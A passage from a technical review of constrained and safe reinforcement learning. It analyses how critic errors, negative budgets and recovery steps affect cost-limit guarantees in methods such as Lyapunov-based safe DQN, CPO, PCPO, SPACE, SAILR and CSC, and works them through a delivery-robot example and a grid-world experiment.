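The exact algorithm stops here because its linear programme requires ε to be zero or higher, and no such value fits a negative budget. The deep versions compute ε̂ as a ratio, which can be negative, and Chow and colleagues' pseudo-code for safe DQN and safe DPI doesn't check its sign.

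With a negative ε, the Lyapunov constraint rules out the baseline itself. The new policy has to lower the expected Q_L by 0.05 at every state:

0.28 (p − 0.464) ≤ −0.05, so p ≤ 0.286

At p = 0.286, the cost of a trip is exactly 1.0, so a single exact update removes the whole violation. The feasibility argument still holds with a negative ε if episodes end or future costs are discounted, because L(x0) still equals d0. If safe DPI moves only halfway to the new solution, each update halves the excess cost instead.

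The constraint requires every state to reduce the cost, which may be impossible in some states. Suppose that at one of the ten steps the robot has to pass through a doorway, where it has only one action, with a cost of 0.15. The constraint there becomes 0 ≤ −0.05, which has no solution. Feasible policies still exist, because going slowly at the other nine steps would bring the total cost down to 0.33. If the algorithm changes nothing at the doorway and cuts the cost by 0.05 at each of the other steps, the trip costs 1.05, which is still over the limit. Setting ε to −0.5/9 at those nine steps and to zero at the doorway would bring the total to exactly 1.

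The constraint has a solution at a state only if the lowest Q_L of any action is at least |ε| below the baseline's average there. If the baseline already takes the action with the lowest Q_L, no solution exists. Chow and colleagues don't describe what their code does when there is no solution. In the version with the entropy term, raising λ(x) shifts probability towards the action with the lowest Q̂_L, so a search that caps λ(x) would end with a policy close to always taking that action. This would be a reasonable fallback, but it depends on how the search is implemented.

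The safety layer for continuous actions has the opposite problem: it nearly always returns an action, even when none satisfies the constraint. In the earlier example, Q_L changes by 0.2a + 0.4a² as the action a moves away from the baseline's action, 0, and the layer uses only the slope of 0.2. For ε = −0.05 it chooses a = −0.25. The true drop there is 0.025, which is half of what the constraint requires and the most any action can achieve. For a worse violation, ε = −0.15, the layer moves further, to a = −0.75, where Q_L is 0.075 higher than at the baseline's action.

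Sikchi and colleagues replace the layer with a logarithmic barrier, −β log(ε − rise), where "rise" is the increase in the cost value over the baseline's action and β sets how cautious the agent is. Each update starts at the baseline, where the rise is zero, so the barrier needs a positive ε. Its gradient at that point is β times the slope of the cost value, divided by ε. If a program evaluated this gradient formula with a negative ε, the sign would flip and the barrier would push the policy towards costlier actions.

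### Clipping the budget at zero

A simple way to avoid unsolvable constraints is to replace a negative ε with zero. The constraint becomes (π − π_B)·Q_D ≤ 0 at every state, which the baseline always satisfies. If the values are exact, the feasibility argument with D_B in place of L gives D_π(x) ≤ D_B(x) at every state, so the new policy's cost is no higher than the baseline's.

The updated policy need not have a lower cost than the baseline, however. Going fast saves the delivery robot time, so it keeps going fast on 46.4 per cent of steps, at a cost of 1.5 per trip, no matter how many updates follow. The violation shrinks only where a lower-cost action is at least as good for the task.

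Clipping makes the constraint less sensitive to the critic's scale. If the critic shrinks all cost differences at a state by the same factor, the permitted policies stay the same, because the right-hand side is zero. But errors in the ranking still matter. If the critic underestimates the cost of the fast action by more than 0.28, it estimates a lower cost for fast than for slow, and the robot goes fast all the time, at a cost of 3.0.

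### The critic misses the violation

Suppose the critic estimates the cost of the same baseline at 0.9 instead of 1.5. The baseline then appears to be feasible with 0.1 to spare, so

ε̂ = (1 − 0.9)/10 = +0.01

If the critic compares fast and slow correctly, the robot may raise the expected cost of each step by 0.01. It then goes fast on half the steps, and a trip costs 1.6. If the critic underestimates the difference in cost between the two actions by half, the same ε̂ allows twice the increase, and a trip costs 1.7.

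The excess of 0.6 equals the error in the estimate at x0. More generally, when the comparisons are right and the policy uses its whole budget, the new policy's cost is

D_B(x0) + (d0 − D̂_B(x0)) = d0 + (D_B(x0) − D̂_B(x0))

The baseline's true cost affects the resulting cost only through the error in its estimate. A baseline with a true cost of 5 and an estimate of 4.4 has an error of 0.6, and would also lead to a cost of 1.6, provided the constraint has a solution at every state.

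The induction proof for safe policy iteration needs π_k to be feasible at every update to show that a Lyapunov function exists. Once a single iterate has a cost of 1.6, above the limit, the proof no longer covers any later policy, even if the critic is perfect from then on.

### Do violations accumulate?

Violations do not necessarily add up after the guarantee is lost, because the formula above contains only the current round's error. An accurate estimate in the next round can correct the violation. The table shows the true cost per trip over successive updates, assuming the robot always uses its whole budget. The comparisons between actions are exact in the first three rows.

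| Error | Negative ε̂ allowed | ε̂ clipped at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost 0.6 too low in every round | 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 … | 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 … |
| Total cost 0.6 too low in the first round only | 1.5, 1.6, 1.0, 1.0 … | 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 … |
| Total cost taken from the previous baseline | 0.2, 1.0, 1.8, 1.8, 1.0, 0.2, then the cycle repeats | 0.2, 1.0, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 … |
| Exact total cost, but the difference between actions halved | 0.2, 1.8, 0.2, 1.8 … | 0.2, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 … |

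A constant error in the baseline estimate keeps the cost above the limit by a constant amount. An out-of-date estimate makes the cost swing around the limit, because the algorithm keeps letting the cost rise after the last update has used up the allowed increase, then keeps lowering it after the violation has gone. Halved comparisons make every correction twice as large as intended, whether it raises or lowers the cost.

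With clipping, the cost can go up but not down, so the policy keeps the effect of the largest underestimate so far. Even an unbiased estimate can therefore push the average cost above the limit. If the errors at x0 are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average excess after 50 updates is about 0.22. Without clipping, the average excess is zero, although the costs of individual policies still fall above or below the limit.

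Estimating the cost at x0 from new episodes of the current policy, as Sikchi and colleagues do, prevents the constant error and the cycle. A cost critic that keeps its weights between rounds can also keep the same error. Chow and colleagues report a broadly similar outcome in their 2019 robot navigation task, where the costs of all the algorithms settled above the limit. They attribute this to function approximation error and randomness, and think the limit was stricter than necessary.

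### Finding a feasible start

In their 2018 planning experiments, Chow and colleagues used a known model to compute the policy that minimises the constraint cost, then started from that policy. Without a model, the agent has to learn this policy through reinforcement learning and may break the limit while doing so. Sikchi and colleagues suggest starting from a simple hand-designed controller instead, though it usually performs poorly at the task.

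Checking a candidate policy is easier, but requires running it. If bumps occur independently, it takes about ten trips to show with reasonable confidence that a robot with a true cost of 0.2 is under a limit of 1, and over 300 if the true cost is 0.9. A cautious first policy therefore takes fewer trips to check and leaves more room under the limit.

For small environments, theory gives an estimate of how many episodes it takes to learn a policy that never exceeds the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) considers environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Its algorithm needs about SAH³/η² episodes, up to constants and logarithms, to find a policy whose reward is within η of the best and whose violation is at most η. Allowing no violation raises this to about SAH⁵/(η²ζ²), which is (H/ζ)² times as many episodes, where ζ is how far below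 the limit the safest policy can get. For the delivery robot, ζ is 0.8 and the ratio is about 160. With a limit of 0.3, the ratio would be 10,000. The guarantee covers the policy that the algorithm returns, but the policies it runs during learning may exceed the limit by a bounded amount.

Chow and colleagues began their 2018 learning experiments with a randomised policy that was probably far over the limit. At the standard obstacle density of 0.3, a robot moving at random for 100 steps would spend very roughly 30 of them on obstacles, while the limits were 1 and 5. With the limit of 5, an accurate critic would give an ε of about −0.25, and the constraint would have no solution in open areas, where one random step makes little difference.

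But the critic was inaccurate at that stage. Cost estimates tend to start near zero, so the first ones probably made the random policy look feasible. The estimated episode length in the denominator would also start near zero, which makes the first values of ε̂ erratic. Chow and colleagues report that the agents nevertheless found safe policies and then stayed within the limit, but the theory does not explain how the agents found those policies.

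### Recovery steps

Most practical algorithms include a separate step for policies that have gone over the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, recognised that CPO's approximations can lead to a bad step. CPO restricts each update to a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy whose size is φ. If some policy in that region satisfies the linearised cost constraint, the ordinary update can repair the violation. If none does, CPO ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the region allows:

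θ_new = θ − √(2φ / (g·H⁻¹g)) H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the expected constraint cost with respect to the policy's weights θ, and H describes how quickly the action probabilities change with the weights. A line search then shortens the step if necessary. The predicted drop in constraint cost is √(2φ g·H⁻¹g). If this drop is 0.1 per update, a robot with an expected constraint cost of 1.5 needs about five updates to return to the limit of 1, and it runs infeasible policies until then.

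Chow and colleagues adapted the idea in 2019. Their safeguard update is plain gradient descent on the constraint cost:

θ_new = θ − α_sg g

where α_sg is a separate learning rate. They note that a much larger rate than in the normal updates brings the policy back quickly but may make it overly conservative. With several constraints, the update lowers the cost that exceeds its limit by the most.

Neither recovery step helps if the algorithm doesn't detect that the baseline breaks the limit. With an estimate of 0.9, the safeguard stays off while the robot's true cost rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Measuring the cost from complete episodes is more reliable, because the average over 20 trips with a true cost of 1.5 has about a 3 per cent chance of falling to 1 or below. The direction of the recovery step still depends on the critic, but the step works as long as the critic ranks the actions correctly.

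Chow and colleagues' other remedy, lowering the limit, requires a large margin here. With the estimate of 0.9, a 10 per cent margin makes ε̂ zero and leaves the true cost at 1.5. The margin must be 60 per cent to bring the true cost down to 1.

It is hard to tell how much the safeguard contributed to the 2019 results. Chow and colleagues included it as an option in their hyperparameter search, alongside the learning rate and batch size, and reported the best combination for each algorithm. Good compliance could therefore come from the Lyapunov constraint, the safeguard or both. Sikchi and colleagues concluded from their own tests that CPO and SDDPG stay near the limit mostly by backtracking after bad steps, and much less through the constrained update. Backtracking starts only after a violation, so it can't prevent the first one.

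### Correcting the cost without giving up the reward

A step that only reduces cost can undo much of what the agent has learned about the task. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) propose PCPO in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*. PCPO first takes an ordinary reward step, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised cost constraint. The second move has no size limit, so PCPO can try to repair a large violation in one update instead of several.

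The price is a weaker guarantee. Write r for the current excess divided by the largest drop that the straight-line approximation predicts within the trust region. Their bound on the next policy's cost is then

d0 + √(2φ(1 + r²)) γ A_max / (1 − γ)²

where A_max is, as before, the largest average change in expected cost at any state. For a feasible policy r is zero and the bound is the same as CPO's. For an excess of 0.5 and a predicted drop of 0.1, r is 5 and the last term is about five times as large, because the policy has to move further and the straight-line approximation gets worse with distance. The theorem assumes exact cost values. Anyone implementing PCPO should also note that the printed constraint lacks a factor of 1/(1 − γ) on the change in cost, which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

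More recent methods adjust the size or direction of the correction. A plain gradient step lowers the cost by roughly α_sg times the squared length of g, so a fixed learning rate overshoots where the cost changes steeply with the weights and achieves little where it is flat. *CSPO* (2026) takes smaller steps where the cost is steep and larger ones where it is flat. The correction disappears once the policy is feasible, and the paper proves that adding it leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged, in the sense of first-order optimality conditions. The analysis assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, and the result about solutions doesn't bound how long the agent spends above the limit before reaching one.

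*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents ACPO, an algorithm for problems that limit the long-run average cost. ACPO starts from a random policy. Its recovery step combines the cost and reward gradients to find a feasible policy that performs about as well as the current one. Where the two gradients conflict, preserving the reward will usually slow the recovery.

### Learning from a teacher that breaks the limit

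Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, start from a related problem. They also use the word "baseline", but theirs is a fixed teacher, such as a policy trained on recordings of a human driver. It may break the limit, perform badly or both. Their algorithm, SPACE, makes three moves in each update:

1. Take a reward step within a trust region.
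2. Move to the nearest policy within a distance h_D of the teacher.
3. Move from there to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised cost constraint.

The second move pulls the agent towards the teacher, even an unsafe one, and the third corrects the cost. If h_D is too small, no policy close enough to an unsafe teacher is feasible. SPACE therefore starts with a small h_D and enlarges it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the last update:

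h_D,new = h_D + v (D_π(x0) − d0)²

Yang and colleagues prove that enlarging the region around the teacher enough makes it overlap with the feasible policies. The increase needed depends on distances between policies. These distances aren't available to the algorithm, so Yang and colleagues use a constant v in the experiments and report that its value has little effect.

The paper also proves that SPACE comes within a tolerance η of a stationary point, where no small permitted change improves the reward noticeably, in a number of updates proportional to 1/η². The proof assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly. It also assumes that the feasible policies and the policies near the teacher each form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted weight vectors is also permitted. Neural network policies generally don't have this property, and the paper calls the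 problem non-convex when it discusses its limitations. The theorem has no term for errors in the cost estimates.

SPACE was the only method to meet the limit on every task in the main comparison, with five runs per task. The other methods added imitation of the teacher to CPO or PCPO, with either a fixed or a fading weight. On average, SPACE had a tenth as many violations as earlier methods and earned 40 per cent more reward. On two simulated robot tasks with a limit of 0.5, SPACE met the limit even when its teacher did not. This teacher earned more reward than a very cautious one. Agents that learned from it improved faster at first than agents with the cautious teacher, but more slowly later on. Keeping h_D fixed reduced the reward, by more than half on one task.

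An unsafe teacher is less harmful in SPACE than an unsafe baseline is in a Lyapunov method, because SPACE uses the teacher only as a guide and builds the cost constraint from the agent's own current policy. If that policy is over the limit and its cost is underestimated, SPACE's third step enforces a constraint that is too loose, as the Lyapunov update does.

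## Which bounds on the violation survive, and what do they require?

The residual bound holds for any critic, but evaluating its right-hand side requires running the new policy. Several published guarantees rely instead on small policy updates, a one-sided condition on the critic, a training penalty that raises the cost estimates, or an environment with a simple linear structure. Another option is to ignore the critic and measure the new policy's cost directly. The published theorems all concern algorithms other than safe DQN, safe DPI, SDDPG and SPPO, although CPO is closely related to SPPO.

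### Small updates: the worst case for CPO

CPO predicts a new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited, so the prediction can be too low. Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves CPO's optimisation problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

D_π(x0) ≤ d0 + √(2φ) γ A_max / (1 − γ)²

A_max is again the largest average change in expected cost at any state. The trust region's size φ limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states the old policy visits. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ.

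One of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) arises because moving probability between actions at one step changes which states the agent reaches at every later step. The other arises because the prediction can be wrong by up to A_max at each of those states, and these errors add up over the episode. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2).

As in the MICE bound, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times A_max for φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, compared with 13 times for γ = 0.9. If no step costs more than 1, the bound at γ = 0.99 excludes no possible violation unless A_max is below about 0.07. With an A_max of 0.1, limiting the excess to 1 would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller. Even a trust region that small doesn't reliably make A_max small, because it limits only the average divergence, and the policy can still change completely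 at a rarely visited state.

The bound assumes exact cost advantages (how much each action adds to the old policy's expected cost), but a more general theorem in the same paper allows for critic error. That theorem holds for any function of the state in place of the true value function, including a badly trained critic. If CPO estimates advantages from the critic's one-step TD errors, minus their average under the old policy, the bound still holds with A_max replaced by the largest average TD error of the new policy at any state. If the critic is wrong by at most e, this replacement is at most A_max + (1 + γ)e. At γ = 0.99, an e of 0.1 can add 279 to the permitted excess, which makes the bound even less informative. The bound still requires the old policy's total cost and all the averages to be exact.

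A user can set φ and γ but cannot compute A_max before the update, because it depends on the new policy and is a maximum over all states. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never breaks the limit, by adding a penalty on the square root of the policy's KL divergence to the constraint, but they don't use it because the steps would be too small. In practice, CPO replaces the exact problem with a linear approximation and a line search on sampled estimates, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either.

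### A one-sided condition: SAILR

Wagener and colleagues put their condition on the critic instead of on the size of the update. Write π_B for SAILR's backup policy, η for the extra estimated cost at which it takes over, and Q̂(x,π_B) for the average estimate over its actions. The takeover rule is "σ-admissible" if, at every safe state and for every action,

0 ≤ Q̂(x,a) ≤ γ

Q̂(x,a) + σ ≥ c(x,a) + γ Σ_x' P(x'|x,a) Q̂(x',π_B)

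where c is 1 when the agent enters the unsafe region and 0 otherwise. The second line says that no Bellman residual is below −σ. The theorem is then

discounted probability of failure ≤ Q̂(x0,π_B) + min{σ + η, 2γ} / (1 − γ)

This holds for any actions the learner proposes, however badly it has trained. SAILR checks each action just before the agent takes it, so it avoids the constraint violations that can come from copying a solution into a policy or averaging over sampled states. But its condition on the critic is much stricter than in the residual bound, which depends only on the sum of residuals along the new policy's path. A single bad state-action pair can raise σ even if the agent never visits it.

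The theorem bounds a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so at γ = 0.99 the bound is uninformative once σ + η reaches 0.01. With σ = 0.001, η = 0 and an estimated failure probability of 0.05 for the backup, the bound is 0.15. Wagener and colleagues' small example graph has γ = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and η = 0.05, so the last term alone is 3 and the bound is uninformative.

If the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, a user can compute σ exactly. With a simulator, the user can at least test single pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the user needs about 15,000 sampled next states to confirm with 95 per cent confidence that a residual measured as zero is no lower than −0.01, and 1.5 million for −0.001. These sample sizes are for one pair, but the definition of σ covers all pairs.

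There are also ways to construct a critic with a small σ. The exact cost value of the backup policy has σ = 0. The lowest of several admissible estimates has a σ no larger than the largest among them, provided the backup takes the action with the lowest estimate. Each exact application of a Bellman operator that picks the lowest-cost next action multiplies σ by γ, so at γ = 0.99 halving σ takes 69 applications. These constructions all require exact values or a known model, which a deep learning method doesn't have.

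SAILR's cost is also simpler than the cost in a general CMDP. The unsafe region is absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters it never leaves. Failure therefore adds a cost of 1 only once, and the total cost of any episode is between 0 and 1. If the expected cost is 0.05, the (discounted) probability of failure in a single episode is also 0.05. In a general CMDP, a delivery robot can bump into someone more than once on the same trip, so the expected cost is less informative about any single trip.

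The proof also works for repeated costs, but the one-sided condition must then also hold at the states that follow a bump. How much a given σ matters depends on the scale of the limit. At γ = 0.99, a σ of 0.001 adds at most 0.1, which is small compared with a budget of 25 but twice a permitted failure probability of 0.05. However, a critic that predicts totals of up to 100 will usually have larger residuals than one that predicts a probability.

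Discounting makes the cost limit a less accurate limit on the probability of failure. A failure at step 100 counts as 0.37 and a failure at step 500 as 0.007, so a robot that fails at step 500 of every episode satisfies a discounted limit of 0.01.

Wagener and colleagues also bound the failures when the learned policy runs without the backup after training. The failure bound then grows by ε, which is how far the learned policy is from optimal in an altered problem where every overridden action ends the episode with a reward of −1. The learned policy may also collect less reward than a good policy would. If the good policy would have been overridden with a discounted probability of 10 per cent, the loss can reach 20 plus ε, out of a maximum of 100.

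### A critic trained to be pessimistic

If no residual is negative, σ is zero and a policy that satisfies the critic's constraint is feasible. That suggests training the critic to overestimate cost. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do this for the probability of a catastrophic failure, in a method called CSC. They adapt a penalty that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed to keep reward estimates low when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, and reverse its sign. The critic minimises

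½ (squared TD error) + α (average Q̂ over stored actions − average Q̂ over the current policy's actions)

The second term raises the estimates for actions the current policy takes and lowers them for actions in the buffer. Let μ(a|x) be the share of action a among the stored transitions from state x. With a table of separate values and unlimited data, setting the derivative to zero gives the residual

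b(x,a) = α (π_k(a|x) / μ(a|x) − 1)

This is positive for actions that are more common under the current policy π_k than in the buffer, and negative for the rest. Its average over π_k's actions is never negative, so the critic overestimates the current policy's cost. Kumar and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for rewards and point out that it does not hold for every action.

That exception is a serious problem for a Lyapunov method. The constraint requires non-negative residuals along the path of the *new* policy, which by design takes some actions more often than the baseline. In the ten-step delivery robot example, suppose the baseline always goes slowly and 5 per cent of the actions in the buffer are fast. Because the baseline never goes fast, the residual for the fast action is −α. With α = 0.1, the critic, though meant to be conservative, underestimates the fast action's cost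 by 0.1, and the new policy exceeds the limit by 40 per cent, whereas without the penalty it would have met the limit exactly.

Two changes to the penalty would repair this. The first is to raise the estimates for the new policy's actions instead of the baseline's. The average residual under the new policy is then at least zero at every state, so the policy is feasible by the residual bound. But the new policy and the critic would then depend on each other, so an algorithm would have to adjust both together until they are consistent. The second is to use a simpler penalty, also from Kumar and colleagues, that omits the term for stored actions. With its sign reversed, this penalty raises every estimate by α times the ratio of a chosen action distribution to μ. In the last row of the table, that distribution gives the two actions equal weight.

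| Critic | Residual, fast | Residual, slow | Probability of going fast | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.286 | 1.00 |
| Raised for the baseline's actions, α = 0.1 | −0.100 | +0.005 | 0.428 | 1.40 |
| Raised for the new policy's actions, α = 0.1 | +0.245 | −0.013 | 0.173 | 0.68 |
| Raised for all actions, α = 0.01 | +0.100 | +0.005 | 0.199 | 0.76 |

All the rows assume unlimited data. With finite data, α must also be large enough to offset the sampling error at each state-action pair. In the earlier obstacle example, the estimate for an action with no recorded hits is 0.05 too low, so the penalty has to add at least 0.05 there. An action missing from the buffer has no sample to correct, and Kumar and colleagues assume that every action occurs at every stored state. They extend the result about averages to linear critics and to very wide neural networks,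 under an approximation in which such networks train almost like linear models. For these critics, α must also exceed a threshold that covers the approximation error, and computing that threshold requires already knowing a good deal about how wrong the critic is.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues do state a theorem for CSC. With χ for the permitted failure probability, it says that with high probability the new policy fails with a probability of at most

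χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2φ) γ A_max / (1 − γ)²

The last term comes from CPO. ζ is the sampling error in the old policy's measured failure rate. The printed bound on ζ shrinks as 1/N with N samples, whereas the usual inequalities give 1/√N. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the new policy's advantages. The new policy stays within χ if Δ is large enough to cancel the two error terms.

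The proof assumes that Δ is positive, but it can be negative. An advantage is a difference between two values, so overestimating the values of the old policy's actions lowers the estimated advantage of all other actions. In the robot example, Δ is −0.045 when the estimated values of the baseline's actions are raised.

The required overestimate, Δ, is also larger than any critic can produce. Since A_max is not known in advance, Bharadhwaj and colleagues replace it with its largest possible value, 2. For φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, Δ must then exceed 28. But they cap the critic's output at 1, so advantages lie between −1 and 1 and no overestimate can be larger than 2. The trust region would have to be about 200 times smaller for any critic to meet the requirement, and that critic would still have to be wrong by nearly the maximum amount everywhere.

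CSC also filters actions while the agent acts, redrawing them until the critic's estimate falls below (1 − γ)(χ − measured failure rate). With χ = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is at most 0.0003. If no action passes after 100 draws, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. The theorem's first lemma then no longer applies, because it assumes that every executed action passes. Wagener and colleagues criticise thresholds of this type for being too cautious where the backup policy is also at risk. SAILR compares the action with the backup, so it stops intervening when the backup is no safer.

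The penalty therefore encourages overestimation but doesn't guarantee that the relevant residuals are non-negative. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that failures still occur when χ is zero, mainly because of network error early in training, which their theory cannot account for precisely.

### Environments with linear structure

Theorists have proved much stronger guarantees for environments where they can bound the error in an estimate. In environments small enough for a table with an entry for every state, several algorithms keep every policy within the limit during learning, with high probability, by solving linear programmes whose size grows with the number of states.

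*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends this to linear CMDPs, which can have very many states. In a linear CMDP, a known function maps each state-action pair to d numbers, called features. The reward, constraint cost and transition probabilities are exact linear functions of these features. The algorithm also needs a policy whose constraint cost is known to be below the limit by some margin ξ.

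Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It fits the expected next-state values to all past data by least squares.
2. It calculates a confidence width for every state and action, which is large if few past transitions had similar features.
3. It uses the widths to make the cost estimate pessimistic and the reward estimate optimistic.
4. It searches for the smallest weight on safety at which a policy's pessimistic cost at x0 meets the limit, and runs that policy.
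5. If even the largest weight fails, it runs the known safe policy.

With high probability, every policy that the algorithm runs over all K episodes is feasible. This "episode-wise" guarantee covers each policy's expected cost, so a single episode's cost can still exceed the limit. Unlike the Lyapunov constraint, this test estimates the new policy's cost directly, so it does not depend on comparing the new policy's actions with a baseline's. An earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs allowed some violations and, as Kitamura and colleagues note, needed computing time that grows as K^H, where H is the episode length (K^H is 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of ten steps).

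The sample sizes in the theory are large. The number of episodes spent on the known safe policy is at most proportional to d³H⁴/ξ², apart from a logarithmic factor. For the delivery robot, where d = 2 is enough, H is 10, and the always-slow baseline has a margin of 0.8, this gives 125,000 episodes before constants and logarithms. With 100 features and 100 steps, it gives 1.6 × 10¹⁴. The bound on lost reward has the form √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, which gives no useful guarantee for the robot until about 50 million episodes. These are upper bounds, and the algorithm may well do better in practice.

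Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. Finding a policy whose reward is within η of the best and whose violation is at most η takes about d²/((1 − γ)⁴η²) draws. For d = 10 features, γ = 0.99 and η = 1, that is 10¹⁰ draws. Allowing no violation multiplies the number of draws by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), where ζ is how far the safest policy's cost is below the limit. For ζ = 10, this factor is 100.

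One result in that paper does contain an explicit term for estimation error. Let f be an upper bound on both the evaluator's error in any policy's total constraint cost and the (suitably scaled) reward that the solver loses on unconstrained problems. A Lagrangian method built from these two parts returns a policy that exceeds the limit by at most 6f. If f is at most ζ/6, tightening the limit by 4f eliminates the violation. This step does not require a linear evaluator, so a neural network would qualify if somebody could certify its f.

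But such a result would still fall far short of making training safe. For ζ = 10, γ = 0.99 and f = 0.5, the theorem requires 16 million rounds, each of which fully solves an unconstrained problem, and allows a loss of 80 out of a maximum reward of 100. It covers only the final policy, which is a random choice among the policies from all rounds. Some of those policies may break the limit, though this does no harm in a simulator.

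A limit at every step needs even stronger assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) requires a known safe action in every state. If the delivery robot's budget of 1 were split into a limit of 0.1 per step, a robot that could not randomise its actions would never be allowed the fast action, although the total budget allows it on 29 per cent of steps.

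These proofs do not carry over to a neural cost critic. A network learns its features during training, so there are no fixed features from which to calculate a confidence width. The linear assumption also guarantees that the critic can represent the expected next value of any function exactly, so the only remaining error is sampling noise, which shrinks with more data. Without that guarantee, a network can have errors that more data never fixes, and measuring the disagreement between several networks does not give a proven width.

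A user can check the assumed margin of the known safe policy by running the policy. Data can disprove the assumption that the environment is linear in the chosen features, but in a large environment it is impractical to collect enough data to confirm it.

### Testing the new policy on fresh episodes

The most direct guarantee needs no critic at all. Freeze the new policy, run it for n new episodes and average the total constraint cost. If every episode costs between 0 and R, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability 1 − ω, the true expected cost is at most the measured average plus

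R √( ln(1/ω) / (2n) )

With costs between 0 and 200, a margin of 5 at 95 per cent confidence takes 2,397 episodes. For a limit of 25, the policy passes if its average cost is 20 or less.

The test requires few assumptions. Its episodes must be independent, have a known maximum cost, and start and unfold as episodes will in later use. The policy must stay fixed during and after the test, and the episodes must not have been used to train or choose it. A user can arrange most of this. The test also covers the policy as it runs, including copying errors, exploration noise and linear approximations, which the theorems about critics leave out.

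The number of episodes needed grows with the square of R/margin, so strict limits require many episodes. In the standard grid-world setting of Chow and colleagues, the total cost of an episode can reach 200 and the limit is 5, so a margin of 5 would be useless and a margin of 1 takes about 60,000 episodes. In their learning experiments, the baseline changed every 50 episodes of 100 steps. A test on those 50 episodes would have had a margin of 17, while the limits were 1 and 5.

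Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds even for the worst possible distribution of costs. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the measured variance, needs about 460 episodes instead of 2,397. Treating the average as normally distributed would suggest that 11 are enough, but this approximation fails when costs are rare and large, and a safety test should catch those cases. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 200 in 15 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest has an expected cost of 30, yet there is a 17 per cent chance that 11 episodes show no cost.

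Repeating the test at each update raises the price again. If 100 infeasible policies each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one will almost certainly get through. Dividing the permitted error among the tests solves this:

| Cost range per episode | Margin | Episodes for a single test | Episodes per test, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.2 | 3,745 | 9,501 |
| 0 to 100 | 1 | 14,979 | 38,005 |
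| 0 to 200 | 5 | 2,397 | 6,081 |
| 0 to 200 | 1 | 59,915 | 152,018 |

For costs between 0 and 200 and a margin of 5, 100 updates need about 608,000 test episodes in total. The same correction applies if a user tests several candidate policies and keeps the one that passes.

The main drawback is that the agent has to run a policy that may be unsafe. Suppose the limit is 25 and the new policy's true cost is 60. The test can stop early because costs are never negative, so a total above 20 × 2,397 settles the result. That happens after about 800 episodes, by which time the agent has exceeded the limit by a combined 28,000. This would mean thousands of collisions on a hospital robot, though in a simulator it only takes computing time.

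Because the limit applies to an average, the test can stay within it by choosing at random, before each episode, between the new policy and a baseline with a known cost. If the baseline costs 10 and no episode can cost more than 200, using the new policy in 7.9 per cent of episodes keeps the expected cost at or below 25, however bad the new policy is. The test then takes about 30,000 episodes instead of 2,397. It also needs a baseline already shown to be well under the limit, and people in the corridor during the new policy's episodes still bear its full risk.

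## How well did the cost limit hold in experiments, and did corrections help?

The theorems don't cover most of what happens when the methods use deep learning, so the case for safe DQN, safe DPI, SDDPG and SPPO depends on experiments. Chow and colleagues tested agents in a grid world in 2018 and with simulated and real robots in 2019. They reported that the agents mostly stayed within the cost limit in the grid world and the simulated locomotion tasks, but exceeded it in a navigation task.

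### The grid world

Chow and colleagues used a 25-by-25 grid in which the agent starts in a corner and has to reach a goal somewhere on the opposite edge. The agent moves one cell at a time and slips to a random neighbouring cell 5 per cent of the time. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 1,000, and each step on an obstacle adds 1 to the constraint cost. In the standard setting, obstacles fill about 30 per cent of the grid. The shortest routes take 24 to 48 moves, so an agent that ignored obstacles would step on roughly 7 to 14 of them. The limits of 5 and 1 therefore force the agent to change its route. But a two-move detour subtracts only 2 from a reward of 1,000, so the returns mostly reflect whether the agent reaches the goal.

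With an exact model, safe policy iteration and safe value iteration both stayed within the limit at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration is a variant that updates its values once per round instead of fully evaluating each policy, and its returns fell as the obstacles grew denser. Four versions of older methods, which replace the limit on whole episodes with stricter surrogate constraints, also stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the cautious starting policy. These runs show that good feasible policies exist, but they don't test the critic because they didn't use one.

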